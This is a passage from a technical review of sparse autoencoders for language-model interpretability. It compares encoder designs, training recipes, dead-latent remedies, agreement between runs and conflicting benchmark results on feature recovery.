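O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this limit in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their theorem covers cases with more features than dimensions where a search could still recover every code with up to K active features, for K of at least 2. In these cases, one linear step followed by a nonlinearity such as ReLU cannot recover all of the codes exactly. Amortised inference computes codes with one trained function instead of a new search for each input, and the amortisation gap is the difference between its codes and the best codes a search could find.

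A linear encoder cannot recover every code when the number of features, N, exceeds the number of input dimensions, M. Suppose one did. When feature 1 appears alone, latent 1 must equal its strength. When feature 2 joins it, latent 1 must stay the same, so feature 2 must add exactly zero to latent 1's reading. The same holds for every pair, so each reading depends on only one feature, and all N readings can vary independently. But the readings are linear functions of an M-dimensional input, so at most M of them can vary independently, which is a contradiction.

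The theorem requires exact strengths for every possible code, so it counts even slight interference as a failure. It does not say how large the errors are on typical inputs. To measure them, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They scored each encoder by the correlation between the true strengths and the matched latents' activations:

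| Known in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| The true codes | An encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than a linear one |
| The true dictionary | The hidden-layer encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the linear one, and a search starting from the linear encoder's output scored highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods |

This data has a lot of interference. With random directions and equal strengths, a dot product's estimate of a feature is typically off by about half the feature's strength, more than twice the error on SynthSAEBench. On that benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels to train logistic-regression probes, which have the same form as a linear encoder with a threshold. The probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.97, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. A linear encoder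 can therefore detect these features well, and most of the autoencoders' shortfall comes from what they learned.

### A better search on a wrong dictionary

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether the encoder or the dictionary was the main problem. They kept the dictionaries of trained autoencoders and replaced the encoders with a search method called FISTA. FISTA is a faster version of ISTA, which alternates between adjusting the activations to account for the part of the input not yet reconstructed and shrinking them towards zero (*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, 2026).

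Replacing the encoder barely improved recovery. When FISTA used the true dictionary, however, it scored at least 0.95 on data like the training data, even with 10,000 features. The inputs therefore contained enough information to recover the features, but the dictionary directions the autoencoder had learned were wrong.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used FISTA while learning the dictionary. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, this method scored about 0.98 from 1,000 samples, and extra data did not close the gap for autoencoders. With 10,000 features, the method's score fell to about 0.3. Sparse coding's advantage in tests with 16 features may therefore disappear in dictionaries of a practical size.

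### Matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical*, whose results on hierarchies came up in the previous section, builds a sequential search into the autoencoder. The method, matching pursuit, has no separate encoder weights. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the decoder bias from the input. Call the result the residual, and set all activations to zero.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction.
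3. Choose the latent with the largest dot product.
4. Add that dot product to the latent's activation.
5. Subtract the dot product times the latent's direction from the residual.
6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Training minimises the squared length of the final residual. Each encoding step reduces that squared length by the square of the chosen dot product, so an extra step never makes reconstruction worse. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents this as a practical advantage over TopK, because researchers can freely raise the number of active latents after training.

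The paper's main argument is that matching pursuit's later choices of latents depend on its earlier ones, which lets it find features that no single linear reading can isolate. It should suit hierarchies in which parent and child directions are at right angles, because subtracting the parent leaves the child's part intact. On four vision models, matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than other autoencoders with the same number of active latents. On a model that embeds both images and captions, it found more latents that responded to both, while ordinary autoencoders mostly learned separate latents for each.

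*From Flat to Hierarchical* notes that matching pursuit's greedy search may miss the best overall combination, and does not present the method as a better design in general. Greedy search also tends to choose merged directions over the separate true ones, as the previous section explained. Matching pursuit is also slow, because 25 active latents require about 25 passes through the dictionary instead of one.

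### Better reconstruction with worse latents

On SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit explained more variance than any other design tested, but its MCC and F1 were poor. To investigate this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between the same 16,384 features by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to as few as 256. All the autoencoders had 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25.

As overlap increased, explained variance rose for matching pursuit but fell for every other design. Matching pursuit's MCC and F1 also fell, so its better reconstruction did not come from finding the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it overfits to the interference, using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error.

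A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the dictionary's 4,096 latents point in random directions unrelated to the residual. In 1,536 dimensions, the closest latent would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the residual, so choosing it would remove less than 1% of the squared error. In 256 dimensions, the similarity would be about 0.23 and the step would remove about 5%. When the search can reduce the error with unrelated latents, training pushes the dictionary less strongly toward the true features.

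The experiment doesn't show that every iterative encoder has this problem. Matching pursuit's tendency to select merged directions could also explain some of the poor recovery, especially in a dictionary with a quarter as many latents as features. Matching pursuit had no dead latents on the benchmark, which is a clear benefit.

### An encoder with five steps

The identifiable sparse autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues propose makes three changes to TopK. It keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, so activations can be negative and one latent can represent two opposite directions. It also penalises overlap between latents that are likely to compete. For each input, the penalty takes the 2k latents with the largest absolute pre-activations and computes

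(sum of (vᵢ · vⱼ)² over all i ≠ j) / 2k

This improves the dictionary's conditioning, meaning different combinations of active latents give more distinct reconstructions. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 in the training loss.

The third change, which Nelson and colleagues use in only one of their two versions, replaces the linear encoder with five repeated steps:

f⁽ᵗ⁾ = AbsTopK(S f⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b))

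Here f⁽ᵗ⁾ is the list of activations after step t, starting from zero, and AbsTopK is the selection by absolute value. The learned matrix S lets active latents raise or lower one another's pre-activations. In the example with the dog in the snow, suppose S makes "dog" and "wolf" each subtract 0.8 times their activation from the other. With a k of 2, the activations are:

| Step | Dog | Wolf | Snow |
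|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike matching pursuit, this search can drop a latent it chose earlier. Nelson and colleagues estimate that the five-step encoder adds 10–15% to training time.

They tested the design on their synthetic data with 4,096 random directions, and on activations from Pythia-160M. The table compares the versions with one and five encoder steps, both of which include the other two changes. The last two columns show how closely separate training runs agree, measured first by the overlap between the sets of active latents and then by the cosine similarity of matched directions.

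| Data and encoder | Squared error | Overlap of active latents | Similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one step | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.933 |
| Synthetic, five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Pythia, one step | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| Pythia, five steps | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On the synthetic data, five encoder steps gave nearly identical codes in every run, which is strong but indirect evidence that they recovered the true features. The data also suits the design unusually well, because feature strengths can be negative and the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features.

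On Pythia, five steps improved reconstruction but made the runs agree less, which resembles the result for matching pursuit on SynthSAEBench. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to difficulties in training rather than to a limit of the encoder. Allowing negative activations increased agreement on Pythia the most, raising the overlap of active latents from 0.398 to 0.631. Adding the conditioning penalty then lowered the overlap to 0.526.

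### Changing the encoder and the learning rule together

The best evidence for iterative encoders comes from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026). Chanin, who reported the failure of matching pursuit, is a co-author. The paper's method, BeFOND, gives each latent a probability of being active and updates all the probabilities together over several steps. A latent that is probably active lowers the probabilities of others with similar directions, unless the input contains separate evidence for them.

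BeFOND also changes the dictionary's learning rule. Under ordinary gradient descent, if two features' directions are equally wrong, the average gradient for a feature that fires on 0.1% of inputs is only a hundredth as large as for one that fires on 10%. BeFOND approximately corrects for this difference, so the dictionary can learn rare features about as fast as common ones.

At every level of feature overlap on SynthSAEBench, BeFOND had a higher MCC than the other methods Vafaii and colleagues tested, and its MCC fell only modestly as overlap increased. Removing the interactions between latents reduced recovery more when features overlapped more, which supports the idea that explaining away contributes to the improvement. An iterative encoder therefore need not overfit to interference.

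They also trained dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens. At the largest width, classifiers using a single BeFOND latent averaged 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka. BeFOND had a larger advantage on RAVEL, which tests whether a researcher can change one attribute of an entity without changing others, scoring 0.827 to BatchTopK's 0.748.

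Another iterative method, which trained its decoder with the standard Adam optimiser, reached only 75.1% accuracy and 0.685 on RAVEL, so iterative encoding alone does not explain BeFOND's results. The language-model evidence covers a single layer, and the repeated steps require more compute.

### When a stronger encoder is worth its cost

It makes sense to start with a linear encoder, then test an iterative search such as orthogonal matching pursuit on the finished dictionary. Testing it on a few thousand inputs takes little time and requires no retraining. If the search detects labelled concepts better at the same L0, the linear encoder was losing information that the dictionary could have captured, and the search may be worth using wherever accuracy matters more than speed. Lower reconstruction error alone doesn't justify the switch. When Nelson and colleagues ran orthogonal matching pursuit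 on their Pythia dictionaries, all four versions of the autoencoder showed less agreement between separate runs about which latents were active.

If the search doesn't help, the dictionary itself may be wrong, and the settings in the earlier sections are easier to change than the encoder. Training with an iterative encoder is most promising when features overlap heavily or the dictionary needs to cover many rare features. BeFOND is a better candidate than matching pursuit, but it needs to be compared with a linear autoencoder on the same layer, using at least two training runs of each. For a few known concepts with labelled examples, a linear probe takes less work than either autoencoder.

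## Training: starting weights, dead latents, data and repeated runs

After choosing an architecture, a width and an L0, a researcher still has to choose the starting weights, the learning rate and the amount of training data. Poor choices can leave many latents unused or end training before the directions have settled. Even with good choices, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn quite different dictionaries.

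### Two training recipes

The table compares the recipe that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use on SynthSAEBench with one that Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) use for language models in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B.

| Setting | SynthSAEBench | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
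| Latents | 4,096 | 16,384 or 65,536 |
| Activation vectors | 200 million | 500 million |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training steps | About 195,000 | About 244,000 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | None listed | 1,000 steps |
| Learning-rate decay | Final third | Final fifth |
| Inputs removed | None | Start-of-text tokens and very long vectors |

On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a learning rate of 0.0003 with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This partly offsets the small average gradients of latents for rare features. Too high a learning rate makes training unstable. Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate at which training converges is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of latents, so quadrupling the number of latents halves the maximum rate.

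A batch of 1,024 samples contains about 410 examples of the benchmark's most common feature, but the rarest feature appears only about once every two batches. Over 200 million samples, even the rarest appears about 100,000 times. Random differences between batches keep moving the weights after they are close to a good solution, so the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the final third of training to let them settle. For activations with d dimensions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiply the number of samples by (d/768)^0.6, so doubling d requires about 1.5 times as many samples.

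Other settings depend on the design. For L1 autoencoders, the penalty coefficient rises from zero over the first third of training, because a full penalty at the start, when random directions reconstruct very little, could switch latents off before they learn anything. For JumpReLU, the thresholds start at 1 and the window around each threshold is 1 wide, compared with 0.001 in the original method. With these settings, neither design had many dead latents.

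Real activations need extra precautions. Ghosh and colleagues remove vectors more than ten times as long as a reference length. At the same relative error, a vector ten times as long adds 100 times as much to the loss, so a few such vectors could dominate training. A learning-rate warm-up starts with a low rate, which prevents large steps before Adam has a good estimate of typical gradient sizes.

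### Why latents die

Like a ReLU latent, a TopK latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. With 16,384 latents and a k of 32, the average latent fires on only 0.2% of inputs. The latents that fire move closer to the data, which makes them harder to displace.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures. The problem tends to worsen with width, and they cite a dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive. Dead latents also make the dictionary effectively narrower. If half of 4,096 latents die, the other 2,048 have to represent all the features, which makes hedging more likely.

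One of Gao and colleagues' two remedies is tied initialisation, which starts each latent's encoder vector equal to its decoder direction. Suppose a latent has encoder vector w and decoder direction v, both of length 1, and is the only one active on an input x. With no biases, its activation is w · x, and its firing changes the squared error by

(w · x)² − 2(w · x)(v · x)

If w equals v, the change is −(v · x)², so firing always reduces the error. If w and v are independent random directions, the second term averages to zero and firing increases the error on average. Training would then lower the latent's activations, possibly until it stopped firing. The two vectors are set equal only at the start, and training can then move them apart. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reaches the same starting point in the opposite order, by drawing random encoder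 vectors and copying them to the decoder, scaled to length 1.

### Reviving dead latents

The second remedy is an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. Let e be the residual x − x̂, and let ê be a reconstruction of e from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. The total loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Both language-model recipes set α to 1/32. Training treats e as a fixed target in the second term, so the live latents do not change to make e easier for the dead latents to reconstruct.

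Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the live latents reconstruct (2, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 1). A dead latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a pre-activation of 0.5, so it contributes (0.3, 0.4) and leaves an error of (−0.3, 0.6). Gradient descent therefore turns the latent's direction towards (0, 1) and raises its pre-activation on similar inputs. Once this pre-activation is among the top k, the latent joins the main reconstruction and learns normally.

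With tied initialisation and the auxiliary loss, only 7% of the 16 million latents in Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use up to 384 dead latents at a time in the auxiliary loss, half the number of input dimensions. If fewer are dead, they reduce the loss in proportion, so with 96 dead latents it has a quarter of its full weight.

The definition of "dead" affects which latents the auxiliary loss trains. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a window of about 164,000 tokens (just over 20 batches of 8,192). A latent that correctly fires once in a million tokens would usually count as dead under the shorter window, and the auxiliary loss could pull it away from its feature. The window should therefore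 be several times longer than the expected gap between appearances of the rarest features of interest.

The loss does not always work. On SynthSAEBench, more latents died when L0 was as low as 15, especially in Matryoshka autoencoders. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but far less often than once per window. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training settled into a poor local minimum.

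Matryoshka autoencoders need a different auxiliary loss because each nested group has its own residual. Suppose a dead latent in the first group should learn "animal", but later latents for individual species already contain the animal direction. The full dictionary's residual then contains almost none of that direction, so the standard auxiliary loss would train the dead latent on something else. The first group's residual still contains "animal", so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train each group's newly added dead latents on that group's residual. This improved recovery and reduced the number of dead latents, most clearly at low L0, but did not eliminate them.

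### How much two runs share

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, recommends reporting the share of dead latents, the rate of duplicates and the stability of latents across random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Researchers can test the effects of the starting weights and the data order separately by giving each its own seed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares runs that differ only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two runs one-to-one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared. In dictionaries of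 about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M for 8 billion tokens, 42% were shared.

The 30% figure won't hold for every sparse autoencoder, since the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiments fell with more latents or a higher k and rose with longer training. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in one run's dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so a single run can miss interpretable latents.

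Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. By this looser test, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Latents that almost never reappeared fired less often than stable ones and more often responded to punctuation or word fragments. Removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four for every stable one to compensate for their lower firing rate.

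*Position* measures agreement by applying the MCC formula to two learned dictionaries instead of a learned dictionary and the true one. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on 500 million tokens from Pythia-160M, scored about 0.80. This is close to a best case, because the team chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. The score is an average similarity, so it is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's share of strict matches. Average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent group of latents and 0.51 for the rarest.

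The studies disagree about which design is most consistent. *Position* found the highest agreement for TopK and BatchTopK, while Paulo and Belrose found that L1 autoencoders agreed more than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 also favour L1:

| Method | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
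| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |

The L1 autoencoder was consistent but reconstructed worst. The L1 autoencoders in *Position* had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average agreement. The ranking may therefore depend on the language model and on how well each design was trained.

### Whether agreement implies correctness

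Two runs can match and still be wrong, because an error that lowers the training loss should appear in every successful run. For example, two runs that both learned the tilted latent from the earlier low-L0 example would match perfectly on that latent, although its cosine similarity with the true feature would be only 0.96.

In Wang and colleagues' test with 100 known features, described earlier, the plain autoencoders' latents had an average similarity of only 0.48 to the true features but 0.57 to their counterparts in other runs. If different runs made independent errors, a latent with similarity c to the true direction would have a similarity of about c² to its counterpart, which for 0.48 is 0.23. Even if some latents were perfect and the rest random, the average similarity between runs would be only about 0.48. The runs must therefore have shared many of their errors.

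The ordered autoencoders in the same test had a similarity of 0.81 with the truth and 0.66 with one another, which is what independent errors would produce. *Position* treats agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery, because agreement stayed below recovery in its own synthetic tests, but the plain autoencoders agreed with one another more than they matched the truth.

Chance can also inflate both scores. In one of *Position*'s tests, 80 latents had to represent 800 features in 20 dimensions. The MCC was 0.74 between the latents and the true features, and 0.62 between runs. By a rough calculation, random directions would score about 0.67 and 0.5, so neither result is strong evidence of recovery.

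Runs can disagree even when they recover the true features well. When *Position* used 160 latents for 80 features, the MCC was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs. The first score covers only the 80 best-matched latents, while the second also includes the 80 surplus ones, which can differ between runs without affecting recovery.

Different runs can also recover the same subspace but different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the inputs often allow several equally sparse codes. In autoencoders trained on GPT-2, unstable latents from different runs also occupied similar subspaces. Researchers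 should therefore check whether the combined subspace of unstable latents recurs across runs before dismissing them as noise.

### Attempts to make runs agree

Archetypal autoencoders, which Thomas Fel and others introduced for vision models in 2025, anchor the decoder directions to representative points derived from the data. This limits how far runs can diverge, but *Position* warns that it may also limit what the dictionary can represent. Anchoring could also make runs agree on wrong directions, so the method needs testing against known features.

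Wang and colleagues' ordered autoencoder extends the Matryoshka method from a few nested groups to one for every latent. Its loss is a weighted average of the reconstruction errors from the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on. In the synthetic test, they also froze the latents one at a time, starting with the first, so that later ones could learn from a stable base.

The large gain in recovery on synthetic data did not fully carry over to Gemma-2-2B. With 4,096 latents, ordered autoencoders learned their latents in a more consistent order than Matryoshka autoencoders, but had lower average agreement. Their agreement was higher than that of a Matryoshka autoencoder with randomly chosen groups only in the early part of the dictionary, up to somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. A consistent order makes latents easier to look up but does not make their directions more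 accurate.

Several runs can also be combined. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new autoencoder from the 16,384 directions most likely to reappear across runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had more stable latents. Training several autoencoders multiplies the compute needed, and selecting directions that recur also keeps any errors the runs share.

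### How much data is enough

The answer depends on whether the goal is good reconstruction or reproducible latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared smaller amounts of data with a reference run on 500 million activation vectors. On Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents and a k of 80 preserved 97.9% of the language model's predictive performance, relative to deleting the activations, after training on 5 million vectors. The reference preserved 98.7%. Using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, they also measured the share of latents that matched the reference:

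| Activation vectors | BatchTopK | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction error therefore levelled off long before the latents became reproducible. A researcher who stops training when the error flattens may end up with a dictionary whose directions were still changing.

The percentages are harder to interpret on their own because they measure the match to another trained autoencoder, not to the true features. Without a second run on 500 million vectors, we also do not know the highest match to expect. The paper states that every run had the same number of training steps and used each selected vector only once. These statements cannot both be true if the batch size was fixed, so some of the improvement may come from longer training instead of more varied data.

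The runs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs of L1 latents, the matching latents are at the same position in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen if the starting weights were independent. If so, runs with different starting weights might agree less.

More training data does not remove all disagreement between runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never reappeared in other runs fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

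Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a more varied selection of activation vectors could replace a larger one. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly picks the vector farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million vectors on Gemma-2-2B, the vectors it picked were 29% longer on average than those in the full data. Training on them gave worse reconstruction than training on a random selection, but automated interpretability scores were higher in 79% of comparisons.

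Part of that interpretability gain may come from a lower L0. With k = 80 and 5 million vectors, the BatchTopK autoencoder had an L0 of 80 after random selection but 51 after farthest-point sampling. A threshold learned from the unusually long vectors that farthest-point sampling selects is probably too high for ordinary ones. Random selection is the safer default because it preserves how often features occur, although rare concepts may need extra examples.

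For a new layer, a researcher can train two autoencoders from different starting weights and measure how closely they agree at several amounts of training data, such as 100, 200 and 400 million tokens. Each amount should have its own complete runs, including learning-rate decay, because weights that have not settled will lower the agreement. If agreement is still rising at the largest amount, more data is likely to help. If it has levelled off at a low value, changing the L0 or the width is a better next step.

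## Which architectures recover known features best

Two studies from 2026 compared several architectures on data with known features, with conflicting results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best on SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues found that plain TopK did best, both on their own data and on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka came last.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

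Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They ran each setting with five random seeds, and the results varied so little between seeds that chance cannot explain the main differences.

Matryoshka had the highest MCC and latent F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but it reconstructed the data poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly to each other on every measure, and their F1 was almost identical at an L0 of 20 or 25. Matching pursuit, which overfits to interference, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1.

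No design came close to full recovery. Chanin trained the same five designs at seven L0 values for a later audit of benchmarks, and the MCC of the 35 autoencoders ranged from about 0.56 to 0.79. As L0 rose, MCC stayed level or rose slightly, but F1 fell steadily for every design except Matryoshka, where it peaked at an L0 of 25 to 30. The extra firings at high L0 were therefore mostly false positives from latents whose directions were no worse than at lower L0.

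For comparison, the logistic-regression probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the true labels had an average precision of 0.980, recall of 0.968 and F1 of 0.974. On average, about 2% of a probe's positive predictions were wrong, and it missed about 3% of its feature's appearances. A latent with an F1 of 0.88 and equal precision and recall fires wrongly 12% of the time it fires and misses 12% of its feature's appearances.

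The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers used labelled data to choose the threshold that gave each probe its highest F1 but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero. Choosing each latent's threshold the same way would probably narrow the gap, since many of the latents' errors at higher L0 are false positives.

The ranking was stable when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the firing rates and the spread of feature strengths, and when they tried deeper trees with two children per feature. Matryoshka generally kept its lead in MCC and F1, and matching pursuit kept its lead in reconstruction.

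However, the L1 autoencoder had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely. The average strengths were between 4 and 5, with a standard deviation of up to 10. A wider spread raised MCC for every design, probably because very strong appearances make a feature's direction easier to find. It also lowered F1, because weak appearances are hard to tell from interference.

Some of that drop in F1 was unavoidable. At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the strengths drawn would be negative, and the generator replaces these with zero. Under the paper's definition the feature still counts as firing in those cases, so even a perfect detector would miss them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why L1 recovers directions so well here. Nobody knows how widely strengths vary in a language model, so L1 is worth including in a comparison.

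### Results with one latent for every feature

Korznikov and colleagues gave their autoencoders the correct width (3,200 latents) and L0 (20), and counted a feature as recovered if its closest latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs in one version of the data, while the rates in the other ranged from about 6% down to about three in a million.

The table compares their results with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The last column gives the MMCS from Korznikov and colleagues' own run on SynthSAEBench, first at an L0 of 20 and then at 100.

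| Design | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso: MCC and F1 on SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues: recovered, equal rates | Recovered, unequal rates | MMCS on SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Not tested | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64, 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | Middle | 0.1% | 7% | 0.44, 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | Middle | 0.1% | 9% | 0.32, 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | Best | 0.03% | 7–9% | 0.31, 0.38 |
| L1 | Best MCC when strengths vary widely | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
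| Matching pursuit | Poor | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

With equal rates, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. With unequal rates, they each explained 71%, and BatchTopK recovered 297 features while JumpReLU recovered 225.

The first version of Korznikov and colleagues' abstract said that sparse autoencoders recover only 9% of true features. The revised abstract limits this claim to three of the four architectures, excluding TopK. They nevertheless call TopK's success an artifact of the simple data, because on a language model, TopK autoencoders with some weights frozen at or near random values scored about as well as a fully trained one.

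That reason is weak. The language-model scores are proxy metrics that do not measure recovery, so similar scores may only mean that the metrics cannot distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. The paper draws this conclusion about the other architectures. TopK's result may still not carry over to language models, but the frozen autoencoders do not show this.

TopK's 99.9% also measures only the directions of its latents. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, interference is so strong that latents with accurate directions can still fire on the wrong inputs. By a rough calculation, if the encoder vectors equaled the true directions, only about 7 of the 20 latents TopK selects would correspond to features that are present. A trained encoder may do better, but the study does not report F1.

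### The bias towards common features

When features fired at unequal rates, the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. Common features dominate the reconstruction error and supply most of the training examples.

The distribution of firing rates shows how little the missing features matter for reconstruction. If BatchTopK's 297 recovered features were the 297 most common, each would fire on at least 2.5% of inputs, and together they would account for about 60% of all feature appearances. If TopK's recovered 43% were also the most common features, they would include some that fire on only 0.09% of inputs and would account for almost 99% of appearances, even with more than half of the features missing.

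Matryoshka recovered a few more features of medium frequency than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did, but missed some of the most common ones.

These limits could also explain the results with equal rates, where every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. That is too rare for BatchTopK if its limit is about 2.5%, but common enough for TopK if its limit is about 0.09%. TopK may therefore have scored near-perfectly and BatchTopK near zero simply because TopK can learn rarer features.

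However, the limit for BatchTopK can vary. On SynthSAEBench, only a few hundred of the 16,384 features should fire on more than 2.5% of inputs. Chanin's BatchTopK autoencoders, which have 4,096 latents, reached an MCC above 0.55, which they could not have done by finding only those features. They must have learned many rarer features too, helped by lower overlap between directions, longer training or both.

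If a dictionary has no latent for a rare concept, that is weak evidence that the language model does not represent the concept. Researchers who need rare features should check for them separately, because their absence barely changes an average over all inputs.

### Why the rankings differ

Differences in the data could explain why the designs ranked differently on Korznikov and colleagues' own features. Those features overlap much more than SynthSAEBench's, and they fire independently, so Matryoshka had no hierarchy to use.

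But Korznikov and colleagues got a similar ranking on SynthSAEBench itself. They present this as confirming their other results and do not discuss the different ranking in the benchmark's paper. Chanin cites their study in the later audit, but only for its random baselines.

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, which could also have beaten Matryoshka in their set-up. But the two studies directly contradict each other on the designs they both tested, with Matryoshka doing better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU in one study and worse than both in the other.

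The two teams used different scores. Matryoshka's MMCS values of 0.31 and 0.38 are close to the 0.35 that a dictionary of exactly the first 4,096 features would get, so they could come from a narrow dictionary that recovers features extremely well.

TopK's scores make this explanation unlikely. A dictionary with 4,096 latents can average at most about 0.5 over all 16,384 features, which it would reach by merging them in groups of four. An MMCS of 0.83 would need about 11,000 latents. Either the dictionaries were much wider than recommended for the benchmark, or the average was over latents instead of features. Korznikov and colleagues do not state the width or averaging method for this run.

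If the dictionaries were wider, the two teams set different tasks, and the best design need not be the same for both.

If the dictionaries had 4,096 latents and the average was over latents, the scores should be at least as high as the MCC. BatchTopK's 0.32 would then be far below the lowest MCC in Chanin's audit, 0.56, even though the audit also included an L0 of 20. That would suggest that training differed greatly.

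Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested L0 values on both sides of SynthSAEBench's true L0 of 34, while Korznikov and colleagues tested only 20 and 100. For a dictionary with a latent for every feature, 20 is too low and 100 is probably too high. All four designs had a higher MMCS at 100 than at 20, but their ranking near an L0 of 34 is unknown.

BatchTopK seems to have trained badly in Korznikov and colleagues' run. At an L0 of 20, it explained 80% of the variance on SynthSAEBench, compared with 90% for TopK, whereas Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on language models. The Matryoshka autoencoders also used BatchTopK, so they would have had the same problem.

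Korznikov and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size and amount of data for their language-model autoencoders, but not for the ones trained on synthetic data. They also don't report how many latents were dead on the synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned their training to the benchmark, but dead latents still seem to have lowered Matryoshka's scores at low L0.

The teams also divided the Matryoshka dictionary differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The benchmark has exactly 128 trees, and their roots are its most common features, so the smallest group has room for one latent per root and none for the descendants. This is ideal for preventing absorption between roots and their children, but a researcher working on a language model would not know the right size for this group.

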